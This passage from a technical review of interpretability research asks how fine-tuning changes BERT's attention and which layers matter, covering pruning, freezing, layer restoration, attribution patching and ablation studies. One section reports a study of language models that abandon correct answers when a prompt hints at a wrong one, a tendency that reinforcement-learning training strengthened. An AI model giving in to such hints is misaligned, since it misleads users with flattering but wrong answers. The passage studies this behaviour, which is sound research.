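With no attention in layers 1 to 6, tokens can't exchange information in the lower half of the network, yet MNLI accuracy falls by only 4.4 points. Removing whole layers from the bottom was the worst strategy Sajjad and colleagues tested. The contrast suggests that much of the damage from removing whole layers comes from losing the feed-forward networks, or from the mismatch between layers, and less from losing attention. Budhraja and colleagues also trained their networks for longer, which may have helped them recover.

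They also measured how far fine-tuning on MNLI moved the query, key and value matrices of the remaining heads. The average change differed by less than 10 percent between any two layers. If parameters change this evenly in an intact BERT too, larger parameter updates in the upper layers can't explain why those layers' attention maps change much more.

*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) argues that in recent large language models, heads in the upper layers are typically less important than those in lower layers. If the vectors of different tokens become nearly alike, their queries and keys do too, and the softmax gives every token about the same weight. This argument is hard to apply to BERT-base because its last layer puts most of its attention on special tokens.

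### Freezing the lower layers

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) froze BERT-base's input vectors and lowest layers, trained the rest, and repeated this with more and more layers frozen. They compared MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing, in which the model must find the word each word depends on grammatically and name the relation.

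On MNLI, accuracy did not drop significantly until freezing reached the last two layers. On SQuAD, it dropped significantly when three or fewer layers were trainable. Parsing performance dropped with even fewer layers frozen.

The depth of the changes in ordinary fine-tuning followed the same order. To measure the changes, Merchant and colleagues took 5,000 tokens, computed how similar each pair was in the pretrained network and in the fine-tuned one, and correlated the two sets of similarities. For MNLI the correlation was still 0.84 in layer 11. The SQuAD network resembled the pretrained one up to about layer 7 and then diverged sharply, while the parser began to diverge at layers 4 and 5.

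A frozen layer can still supply useful features, so Merchant and colleagues also removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest. They report that three layers on MNLI and five on SQuAD performed comparably to the full network. They must be using "comparable" loosely, because Sajjad and colleagues needed at least six layers to keep BERT's MNLI accuracy within three points of the full model's. Parsing again seemed to need more layers.

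The result for parsing is surprising because earlier work had found a good deal of grammar in pretrained BERT's vectors. But pretrained BERT left plenty of room for improvement on Merchant and colleagues' probes for grammatical trees, and their parser did better on these probes from as early as layer 5. They suggest that a parser needs extra layers to work out hierarchical structure, but leave the question open.

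Other differences between the tasks could contribute. The parser was trained for 20 passes over the data, far more than is usual for BERT. Its output layer also uses every word's vector, as SQuAD's does, and both tasks needed more trainable layers than MNLI, which relies on [CLS]. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

Merchant and colleagues always froze layers from the bottom up, so they showed that the lower layers need not change for MNLI, but they did not test whether the upper layers must change. Training the lower layers while freezing the upper ones might work as well.

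### Putting pretrained layers back

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT-large and then restored eight of its 24 layers at a time to their pretrained weights, without further training. (They count from 0, so their layers 0 to 7 are layers 1 to 8 here.) The table gives validation accuracy.

| Task | Fine-tuned | Layers 1–8 restored | Layers 9–16 restored | Layers 17–24 restored |
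|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.5 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 32.9 |
| RTE | 75.5 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 47.3 |
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 59.3 |
| MRPC | 90.2 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 78.2 |

Restoring the lowest eight layers lowered scores by at most 2.2 points, and MNLI accuracy rose slightly. Restoring the top eight reduced MNLI and RTE to about chance and left SST-2 not far above it. Hao and colleagues concluded that the high layers matter more for learning task-specific information.

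MRPC fits this pattern less well. Restoring the middle layers lowered the score by 10 points and restoring the top layers lowered it by 12, a difference of about eight of the 408 validation examples. On this task, changes to the middle layers seem to matter about as much as changes to the top ones.

Hao and colleagues also looked at the loss between the fine-tuned and the restored network. In one direction of their plots, they moved only the parameters of group *G* along the line

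$$\theta_G(\alpha) = \theta_G^1 + \alpha\,(\theta_G^1 - \theta_G^0)$$

where α = 0 gives the fine-tuned network and α = −1 the restored one. For the lowest layers on MNLI and MRPC, the loss stayed low over a wide stretch of this line. For the top layers, it was high by the time α reached −1.

The collapse after restoring the top layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fine-tuned output layer is receiving vectors it was never trained on. Those vectors may still contain the necessary information in a different arrangement, as was mostly the case in the part-of-speech tagger described earlier. Training a new output layer on the restored network would show how much of the loss is due to this mismatch. Restoring lower layers causes less mismatch, since their pretrained and fine-tuned outputs are much more alike.

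In their 2020 study of learning dynamics, Hao and colleagues restored one layer of BERT-large at a time on SST-2, MRPC and MNLI. They did not measure accuracy but how far the final layer's vectors moved, using the SVCCA distance:

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \rho_i$$

Here *c* is the width of the network, and each ρ is a correlation between matched directions in the two sets of vectors. Restoring any one of layers 1 to 11 had little effect. The effect was larger for middle and upper layers, but the color scale runs only to about 0.10.

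Many predictions could change even when the SVCCA distance is small, because SVCCA weights all directions equally and a classifier with two or three labels depends on very few. SVCCA also ignores any change that a linear transformation could undo, even though a fixed output layer can't undo it. The 2019 accuracies are better evidence about task performance, and the two studies agree about the lowest layers.

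The losses for different groups of layers also can't be treated as shares of what fine-tuning achieved. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) gives an example from Laya, a 28-layer encoder based on ModernBERT, a more recent relative of BERT. Laya chooses among options that each have a name and a description. On test questions with switched names, one fine-tuned copy picked the option with the right name but the wrong description 75.0 percent of the time, compared with only 14.4 percent for a copy trained on shuffled names.

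Khan and colleagues copied half of the second network's encoder layers into the first. Copying the lower 14 layers reduced the rate to 35.0 percent, and copying the upper 14 instead reduced it to 35.6 percent. Each half produced about two-thirds of the full improvement, and the two shares add up to 131 percent. In a second pair of networks, the halves produced 21 and 45 percent of the full improvement. They warn that the two halves were trained together, so the figures don't show which layers hold the improvement.

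### Restoring attention alone

All these interventions on BERT, except Budhraja and colleagues' pruning, change the attention parameters together with the feed-forward network, which holds about two-thirds of a layer's weights. So when restoring layers 17 to 24 ruins a network's performance, the cause could be the attention maps, the value and output matrices, the feed-forward networks, or a combination of these.

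A direct test of attention would put pretrained attention maps into the fine-tuned network. Both networks would process the same text, and in the chosen layer each head would use the pretrained network's weights α⁰ with the fine-tuned network's values *v*¹:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{0}\, v_j^{1}$$

Everything else would stay fine-tuned, and the drop in the score would show how much the fine-tuned network depends on the new attention pattern in that layer. A made-up row for "bark" in "[CLS] dogs bark [SEP]" shows how this differs from restoring the whole head. Suppose fine-tuning changed the weights from (0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.70) to (0.07, 0.53, 0.20, 0.20), and the values, reduced to one number per token, from (1, 2, 2, 0) to (1, 6, 2, 0).

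| | Pretrained values | Fine-tuned values |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained attention | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned attention | 1.53 | 3.65 |

Restoring both the attention and the values lowers the output by 3.10. Restoring only the attention lowers it by 2.70, and restoring only the values by 2.12. The separate effects add up to more than the joint effect because the new attention pattern is most useful together with the new values. The reverse test, inserting fine-tuned attention maps into the pretrained network, is therefore also worth running.

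Taking the pretrained map from the pretrained network's own run undoes all of the attention change in that layer. Computing it instead by applying the pretrained query and key matrices to the fine-tuned network's vectors undoes only the change due to the head's own parameters and keeps the change due to shifted inputs. Comparing the two would show how much of the useful change in attention comes from the layers below. Maps from a second fine-tuning run with another random seed would make a good control, since the upper layers' attention differs between runs anyway.

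No published study appears to have done this with fine-tuned BERT. Khan and colleagues did something similar in some respects, intervening on attention in a fine-tuned encoder. In layers 15 to 18 (14 to 17 in their numbering), they blocked attention from the marker in front of each option to that option's name, and the first network's preference for misleading names fell from 66.9 to 16.2 percent on a sample of 320 questions. But blocking a link removes it whether it was learned in pretraining or fine-tuning. They also restored token vectors, but took them from the same network's run on the original names, not from an earlier checkpoint.

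*Reversed Attention* (2024) changed attention in GPT models without changing any weights. It took maps from the backward pass (the computation of gradients) that indicate where more or less attention would have helped, averaged them over training examples, and inserted them into the model. This improved task performance about as much as placing examples in the prompt. Inserting averages of the ordinary attention maps did not help consistently. Changing attention alone can therefore be enough to improve performance on a task, but these maps did not come from fine-tuning.

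Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran an attention-only version of the freezing test on an image classifier. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, they trained a 24-layer network from random weights but made it use another network's attention maps throughout.

| Source of the attention maps | Other weights start from | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own | Random values | 83.0 |
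| Pretrained network | Random values | 85.1 |
| Fine-tuned network | Random values | 85.6 |
| The network's own | Pretrained values | 85.7 |

Attention maps from the pretrained network, which had learned to fill in hidden parts of images, gave 78 percent of the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning. Adapting the maps to the task added only another half point. Maps from the upper layers helped more than those from the lower ones, and copying maps from the last 15 layers worked almost as well as copying them from all 24.

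If BERT behaves the same way, it could learn a task with its pretrained attention almost unchanged, including in the upper layers. But Li and colleagues let every other weight adapt to the inserted maps, so their result doesn't show whether an already fine-tuned network needs its new maps. They also found that the method degrades more than fine-tuning when the type of data changes, and *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that it doesn't work for every pretrained network.

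The closest work to the missing test is from October 2026. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why language models give up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". In two open models, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the last stage of training, which uses reinforcement learning, made such hints more effective. Gupta and colleagues took the checkpoints from before and after that stage and ran each with the other's attention maps in six middle layers. If *s* is the average amount by which a hint raises the probability of the wrong option, they measured

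$$M = \frac{s_{\text{after swap}} - s_{\text{before swap}}}{s_{\text{other checkpoint}} - s_{\text{before swap}}}$$

An *M* of 1 would mean the swap made a checkpoint respond to hints exactly as the other does. On new questions, *M* was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both models and both directions, and answers without hints stayed correct. Most of the difference in how the checkpoints respond to hints therefore passes through attention in those six layers.

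Gupta and colleagues had required in advance that the middle layers have more than twice the effect of any control set. Tulu failed this test in the first round because some random sets of layers reached 0.63 to 0.74. Those sets included a later layer with a head that passes the hint on to the answer. In a second round that excluded such layers, all 20 random sets in each model stayed below 0.3.

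They also swapped queries, keys and values separately. The queries alone accounted for more than half of the difference in OLMo, but none of the three did in Tulu. In Tulu, the values mattered nearly as much as the keys, even though a layer's own attention map doesn't depend on its values.

The same swap would work on BERT, with the pretrained and fine-tuned networks as the two checkpoints. Gupta and colleagues' results don't predict its outcome, because both of their checkpoints were already fine-tuned and the researchers measured one particular weakness, not accuracy on a task. They also chose the six layers because these lie just below the heads that attend most to the hinted answer, so the main swap doesn't rank the network's layers.

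## Whether the layers that change most matter most

Fine-tuning can reverse a head's attention without affecting the network's output, and a head whose attention stays the same can be essential. The table shows three invented heads that each attend to two tokens. A token's contribution is what it would add to the margin for the correct label if it received all of the head's attention.

| Head | Attention before | Attention after | Token contributions | Output before | Output after |
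|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 3, −1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| C | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 3, −1 | −0.6 | 2.6 |

Attention changes by the same amount in heads A and C, a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.37 nats, over half the maximum. Restoring the old attention would lower head C's output by 3.2 but wouldn't affect head A's. Attention in head B doesn't change, yet uniform ablation lowers the head's output from 2.6 to 1.0. Uniform ablation has no effect on head A, although zero ablation would remove its output of 1.0. The network therefore depends on head A's output but not on how the head distributes its attention among the tokens.

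If *c<sub>j</sub>* is the contribution of token *j* and fine-tuning changes its weight by Δα<sub>*j*</sub>, then

$$\text{effect of the change} = \sum_j \Delta\alpha_j\, c_j, \qquad \text{effect of uniform ablation} = \sum_j \left(\tfrac{1}{n} - \alpha_j\right) c_j$$

Measures of how much attention changes use only the weight differences Δα. Because these sum to zero, even a large change has no effect when all tokens contribute the same amount.

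### Heavy attention to tokens that contribute little

BERT's special tokens come close to this case. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through pretrained BERT-base and compared each attention weight with the length of the transformed vector it multiplies. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The vector for [SEP] therefore tends to be short where its weight is large, and its contribution was generally small despite the weight.

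A head that moves attention from [SEP] to a comma may therefore show a large change in attention but hardly any change in output. If attention moves from [SEP] to words instead, the effect on the output should depend on which words gain attention. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but rarity was almost unrelated to attention weight (0.06).

These lengths come from the pretrained network, and fine-tuning can change them. A long vector can also point in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output, so length alone doesn't establish causal importance.

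### Attention change and importance in four language models

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (September 2026) compares change with importance most directly. The researchers fine-tuned all the parameters of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They used two datasets for each of three tasks: sentiment classification (SST-2 and Yelp reviews), question answering (SQuAD and the conversational dataset CoQA) and English-to-French translation (KDE4 and Tatoeba).

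They measured attention change by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For one head, averaged over *N* texts in which text *t* has *W<sub>t</sub>* tokens,

$$\text{change in a head} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t} \frac{1}{W_t} \sum_{i,\,j} P_{tij} \ln \frac{P_{tij}}{Q_{tij}}$$

where *P* is the pretrained attention and *Q* the fine-tuned attention. A layer's change is the average over its heads. Head A above would score 1.76 nats.

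Unlike Jensen-Shannon divergence, KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few rows in which a weight falls almost to zero can dominate the average. This may have happened in Llama-3.2-1B, where the averages were about 7 to 10, compared with 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. If a row starts with all its weight on one token, a divergence of 7 nats means that the token keeps less than 0.1 percent of it. Such a large change would be surprising after two or three training passes at a low learning rate.

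To measure importance, the researchers used edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced. It treats the network as a graph. The nodes are the input vectors, the attention heads, the feed-forward networks and the output. An edge runs from each node to every later node that reads what it wrote. The method estimates how much the output depends on each edge in five steps:

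1. Make a corrupted copy of each input that lacks the information the task requires. For sentiment, the researchers masked words such as "tedious", which another language model had picked out. For question answering they masked the answer in the passage, and for translation the entire English sentence.
2. Run the network on both versions and record what every node sends.
3. Run one backward pass on the original input to find the slope of the output score with respect to each node's input. The score here was the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one, summed over the answer's tokens for the two tasks that generate text.
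4. For each edge, multiply the difference between what the sending node sends in the two runs by the slope at the receiving node.
5. Average over the inputs and take the absolute value.

Suppose a head sends 2.0 to a later feed-forward network for "a sometimes tedious film" and 0.5 when "tedious" is masked, and the slope is 0.4. The estimated effect of corrupting this edge is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4, or 0.6. If the corrupted value were zero, the product would be an edge-by-edge version of Michel and colleagues' mask gradient. Michel and colleagues take the absolute value before averaging, but here it comes afterward, so an edge that helps on half the inputs and hurts on the other half can score zero.

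### How far the estimate matches real patching

The exact version of this test, activation patching, inserts the corrupted value into the original run and measures the output. It needs a separate run for every edge, while the estimate needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all edges. Syed and colleagues compared the two in a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27 percent of the variation in the real effects, and the researchers judged them to be about twice the size of those effects. For the edges with the largest errors, the output changed nonlinearly as the value moved from original to corrupted, so the slope at the starting point overestimated the total change. The method still outperformed its main rival on two of three tasks at recovering the sets of edges that earlier researchers had identified by hand.

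*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes a later variant that uses integrated gradients to reduce this problem. The 2026 study used the original method, but the researchers checked its results with real patching. They replaced the values carried by the 400 highest-scoring edges in each network with the corrupted values. Performance fell by 79 to 86 percent, compared with 44 to 67 percent for 400 random edges. The gap was statistically significant for all 12 combinations of model and task they tested. When they instead set all but the top 400 edges to zero, the networks retained at least 90 percent of their performance.

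These two checks are hard to reconcile. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, so a random 400 would include about five of the top 400. If the top 400 are nearly sufficient by themselves, corrupting the random set should do little harm, yet it lowered GPT-2's performance by 55 to 67 percent. Corrupted values may disrupt the network in a way that zeros don't. Either way, the patching check supports the top 400 edges as a group, not the scores of individual edges or layers.

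The edge scores depended somewhat on the choice of mask. When the researchers replaced the mask with another word in GPT-2's sentiment task, the new scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 or 0.72 with the original ones.

### Concentrated importance, but no reported correlation

The researchers added up the scores of the top 400 edges in each layer and found that a few layers held most of the total. They measured spread by dividing the entropy of the distribution over layers by its maximum. The results ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, equivalent in a 12-layer network to an even spread over about 2.7 and 6.3 layers. Attention change was more evenly spread in every case, and the layers that changed most often did not have the highest importance.

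Part of this contrast comes from the method. The importance totals count only the top 400 edges, which makes them more concentrated, while the attention totals include every head. The importance totals also cover feed-forward networks, so a layer could rank high even if its attention did little. An edge usually connects nodes in different layers, so the ranking also depends on which layer each edge is counted toward.

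The paper describes change and importance as "only weakly correlated" but gives no correlation coefficient for the layers. It relies on plots and entropies, and entropies cannot establish a weak correlation. If four layers accounted for 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the attention change and for 90, 7, 2 and 1 percent of the importance, the entropies would be 0.92 and 0.29, but the rank correlation would be 1. The plots are better evidence because they show that the peaks often fall in different layers, but the overall strength of the correlation remains unknown.

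The researchers calculated importance only in the fine-tuned networks. A layer that was essential before fine-tuning and stayed the same would have high importance and low change, like head B. The comparison can't distinguish such a layer from one that became important through a small adjustment.

Another experiment suggests that changing important components affects performance on other tasks. Fine-tuning on one task usually hurt performance on a different kind of task, and it hurt more when the two tasks shared more of their top 400 edges. When the researchers froze the shared components during fine-tuning, performance on the other task was 2 to 84 percent better than with ordinary fine-tuning in all nine cases they tested. They report no comparison with freezing an equal number of random components, which might also have limited the damage.

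GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, like BERT-base, but each of its tokens can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and it gives its answer as text. Its important layers therefore needn't correspond to BERT's. The distribution of attention change across layers also varied with model and task in this study, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues found that BERT's top layers usually change most. The warning against using attention change as a stand-in for importance still applies to BERT. Ablations of BERT support this warning, since Michel and colleagues found the largest losses in layers 8 and 9, not in layers 11 and 12.

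### Whether the change itself matters

Detecting a change that matters, like head C's, requires undoing the change rather than disabling the head. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* does this for the 32-layer search model described earlier. The researchers restored the pretrained attention matrices in six consecutive layers in one test, and in every layer except those six in the other. The feed-forward networks stayed fine-tuned in both tests.

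They measured these effects with a ranking score that is higher when the relevant document ranks nearer the top, then compared them with how much each window of six layers had gained in three kinds of attention. "Kept" means only this window had fine-tuned attention, and "restored" means only this window went back to pretrained attention.

| Kind of attention | Correlation with score gain when kept | Correlation with score change when restored |
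|---|---|---|
| To rare words | 0.92 | −0.89 |
| From the document to the query | 0.71 | −0.68 |
| To another copy of the same word | 0.37 | −0.63 |

Fine-tuning mattered most in the windows that gained the most attention to rare words. The correlations are less certain than they look because neighboring windows share five of their six layers, so the 27 windows provide far fewer than 27 independent observations. With windows of three or four layers, the correlations for rare words were still about 0.8 in absolute value.

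Layers 10 to 18 mattered most. Windows of layers in this range raised the ranking score by more than 0.4, out of a total gain of 0.71 from fine-tuning, although this includes whatever the fine-tuned feed-forward networks achieve on their own. Layer 29 was an exception, because restoring it was among the most harmful single-layer changes even though attention to rare words fell from layer 20 on.

This result is compatible with the 2026 study of four models. That study compared the total amount of change with the importance of whole layers, while this one compared selected kinds of change with the value of fine-tuning those layers. The researchers chose kinds of attention that should help according to search theory, which may be why the relation was so strong. A measure of total change would also count shifts like head A's.

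For BERT, the freezing tests by Merchant and colleagues come closest to comparing how much layers change with how much they matter. They found that fine-tuning on tasks that needed more trainable layers also changed the vectors in lower layers. But they compared vectors, not attention.

### Do gradients agree with interventions?

Researchers use several gradient methods, including edge attribution patching, in place of interventions. How closely these methods agree with interventions varies greatly with the task and with what the gradient measures.

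In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small Transformers from scratch to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each Transformer had four layers, and each layer had four heads and a feed-forward network, making 20 components in total. Ye ranked the components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their value and output weights, and again by the accuracy lost under mean ablation, using lists longer than those in training. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting. Among the ten sorting networks, it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages.

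The errors followed a pattern. The table counts the heads in the sorting networks whose gradient rank was at least six places too high or too low compared with their ablation rank. There were 40 heads per layer across the ten networks. (Ye counts layers from 0.)

| Layer | Average gradient size | Heads ranked too high by gradient | Heads ranked too low by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.139 | 10 | 6 |
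| 2 | 0.172 | 21 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.093 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0 | 17 |

Ye calls the heads with inflated ranks "gradient bloats" and those with deflated ranks "hidden heroes", and concludes that gradients systematically invert the roles of early and late layers. This describes a tendency in the largest errors, but "invert" is too strong for the rankings as a whole because the average correlation is still positive.

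The names "bloat" and "hero" can also be misleading. In the sorting networks, ablating the two most extreme bloats together lowered accuracy by 25 points, compared with 14 points for the two most extreme heroes. Ablating one bloat lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points on average, but ablating all of a network's bloats lowered it by 43.8. Ye presents this as 14 times the expected damage, although that ratio compares one head with a whole group. Each network had about 3.5 bloats, so their separate effects would add up to about 11 points, and the actual loss was about four times as large. This is still strong evidence that the heads compensate for each other, and it means that the gradients were partly accurate about them and the single ablations were misleading.

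The error may run in a different direction in BERT. In Ye's sorting networks, gradients were largest in the lower half, while Tomihari and Sato found that the top layer of pretrained RoBERTa had by far the largest share of the gradient. If a layer's position inflates its gradients regardless of its importance, a ranking by weight gradients would overrate RoBERTa's upper layers. Ye's result is also weak evidence about Michel and colleagues' mask gradients, which don't measure sensitivity to the weights.

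Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *First Attentions Last*, found better agreement in GPT-2. They measured the gradient with respect to each layer's attention output on four collections of text, and it was largest in the first layer on all four. They then removed the attention from one layer at a time, and perplexity rose far more for the first layer than for any later one. This agreement on the first layer doesn't show that the two measures would rank the remaining layers alike.

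This doesn't make layer 1 the most important in fine-tuned BERT either. Kovaleva and colleagues found that making attention uniform in that layer did little or no harm on the three tasks they discuss, whereas Kim and colleagues removed the attention output completely. GPT-2 was also predicting the next word, which may depend more on information from neighboring tokens than sentence classification does.

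### Forcing a head to attend

Removing a head disables everything it does. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, tested attention itself by forcing a head to place a chosen total weight *C* on particular tokens. If *H<sub>ik</sub>* are the head's scores before the softmax and *Y* is the set of target tokens, each target gets the score

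$$\tilde{H}_{ij} = \ln\left(\frac{C}{|Y|\,(1-C)} \sum_{k \notin Y} \exp(H_{ik})\right)$$

The target tokens then receive exactly *C* of the attention in total, and the other tokens keep their proportions. The main test was choosing the right German pronoun for "it", which depends on the gender of a noun that may appear in an earlier sentence. The study used EuroLLM 1.7B, a translation-oriented language model with 384 heads, and tested ten links for each head, such as the link from the German pronoun to the German noun. For each link, it set *C* to 0.99 and recorded the change in accuracy. It then compared the results of these 3,840 interventions with the gradient of a loss with respect to the same attention weights.

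| Predictor | Rank correlation, all links | Rank correlation, links where forcing helped |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Average attention weight | 0.18 | −0.14 |

Over all the links, the gradient predicted the effect no better than the attention weight did, but it did much better among links that improved accuracy. Maka and colleagues' explanation is that forcing a head towards one token also takes attention away from others. When accuracy falls, that lost attention may be the cause, and the gradient for the chosen link doesn't measure it. On a simpler task, choosing which of two names completes a sentence, the correlation between the gradient and the effect over all links was 0.69.

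They also tracked the gradients in three heads as they raised *C* from 0.01 to 0.99. The gradient often changed sign for single examples, but the average over the dataset changed steadily. These sign changes are a different problem from the saturation discussed earlier, where the slope shrinks but keeps its sign. They are also a reason to average over many examples before ranking anything.

Some heads attended strongly to a relevant word without affecting the result. One head in layer 14 linked the translated pronoun to the original one, yet accuracy stayed within its margin of error whether the head gave that link 1 percent of its attention or 99 percent. As with head A, a large change in attention made no measurable difference. Maka and colleagues suggest that other heads supply the same information.

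Other heads were more like head C. Forcing one link in layer 19 raised pronoun accuracy by 2.8 points from 83.1 percent. Maka and colleagues then trained only that layer's query and key matrices to produce the same pattern, which raised accuracy by 2.7 points and left general translation quality almost unchanged. A change in one head's attention can therefore affect accuracy even though it might barely change the layer's average. The test shows where more attention would help, but not which attention the network already relies on.

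### Rankings that depend on the method

Two methods can disagree even when both use attention and are meant to measure the same thing. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, ranked all 144 heads of pretrained BERT-base by how well they encode grammatical relations. One family of methods finds the words that attend most to a verb or other governing word. The other masks the governing word and finds the words whose attention changes most. Each family had two versions, one based on attention weights and one on the lengths of the weighted vectors.

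For subjects, objects, two kinds of modifier and repeated mentions, rank correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.99 within a family but only from −0.01 to 0.25 between families. Ma and colleagues argue that both families give heads high scores for linking words that often occur together, whether or not the words are grammatically related. To correct for this, they lowered the rank of heads that also scored well on ungrammatical sentences or on wrongly paired words. Agreement between the families then improved.

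The rankings also depended on the choice of sentences. Across subsets that differed in length, number of clauses or distance between the related words, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.38 without the correction and from 0.75 to 0.96 with it.

These methods measure what a head encodes, not what happens when it is disabled, so the low agreement isn't evidence against gradients or ablations. But it does mean that comparing a ranking of pretrained BERT's heads from one study with a ranking of fine-tuned BERT's heads from another would show little if the studies used different methods. The rankings could be almost unrelated even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

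### A before-and-after test for BERT

No study appears to have ranked BERT's layers by the same measure of causal importance before and after fine-tuning. The experiment would be fairly simple:

1. Train an output layer on the frozen pretrained network, then fine-tune the whole network from that point. Both versions can now do the task, and they start from the same output layer.
2. Run the same validation examples through both versions and record the margin *m* for each example.
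3. In each version, replace the outputs of all 12 heads in one layer with that version's own averages, and record the new margin *m<sub>−l</sub>*. Repeat this for every layer.
4. Calculate each layer's share of the total effect:

$$I_l = \mathbb{E}_x \left| m(x) - m_{-l}(x) \right|, \qquad s_l = \frac{I_l}{\sum_k I_k}$$

5. Measure each layer's attention change on the same examples.
6. Repeat everything with several random seeds and compare the rankings.

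Using shares corrects for the larger margins of the fine-tuned network. Spearman's rank correlation for *L* layers is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_l d_l^2}{L(L^2-1)}$$

where *d<sub>l</sub>* is the difference between a layer's two ranks. The next table gives invented results for a six-layer network.

| Layer | Attention change | Share before | Share after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 12% | 7% | −5 |
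| 2 | 0.02 | 22% | 16% | −6 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 28% | 27% | −1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 20% | 25% | +5 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 11% | 15% | +4 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 7% | 10% | +3 |

The layers' importance rankings before and after fine-tuning have a correlation of 0.77. How much a layer's attention changed is almost uncorrelated with its importance after fine-tuning (0.03) but strongly correlated with its gain in importance (0.71). In this network, the layers that changed more tended to gain more importance, but they started from a low level. A study that measured importance only after fine-tuning would therefore miss this relationship.

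With only 12 layers, a single correlation in BERT-base would need to be about 0.59 or higher to be significant at the 5 percent level. More seeds would make each layer's rank more reliable, but they wouldn't add layers. They would also show how closely fine-tuned copies agree with each other, which provides a baseline. A correlation of 0.6 between the layer ranks before and after fine-tuning would be a sign that fine-tuning reordered the layers if two fine-tuned copies correlate at 0.95, but not if they correlate at only 0.6. Fine-tuning on a control task with arbitrary labels would show how much reordering happens without any useful learning.

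The pretrained version is the weak point of the design, because a classifier on frozen vectors may perform so badly that its margins are mostly noise. Named-entity recognition would be a good first task, since Devlin and colleagues used frozen vectors for it and came within half a point of full fine-tuning. For tasks that use only [CLS], the measure of attention change in layer 12 should cover only the [CLS] row. Measuring change on Wikipedia and importance on film reviews could hide a real relation between the two, because Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed BERT's vectors much more on text from the task's own domain than on other text.

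Ablating one layer at a time can also miss the importance of layers that compensate for each other, as heads do in Ye's networks. Ablating each pair of neighboring layers would catch some of these cases. With ten seeds and two versions of BERT-base, the single-layer ablations take 240 runs over the validation set and the pairs take another 220.
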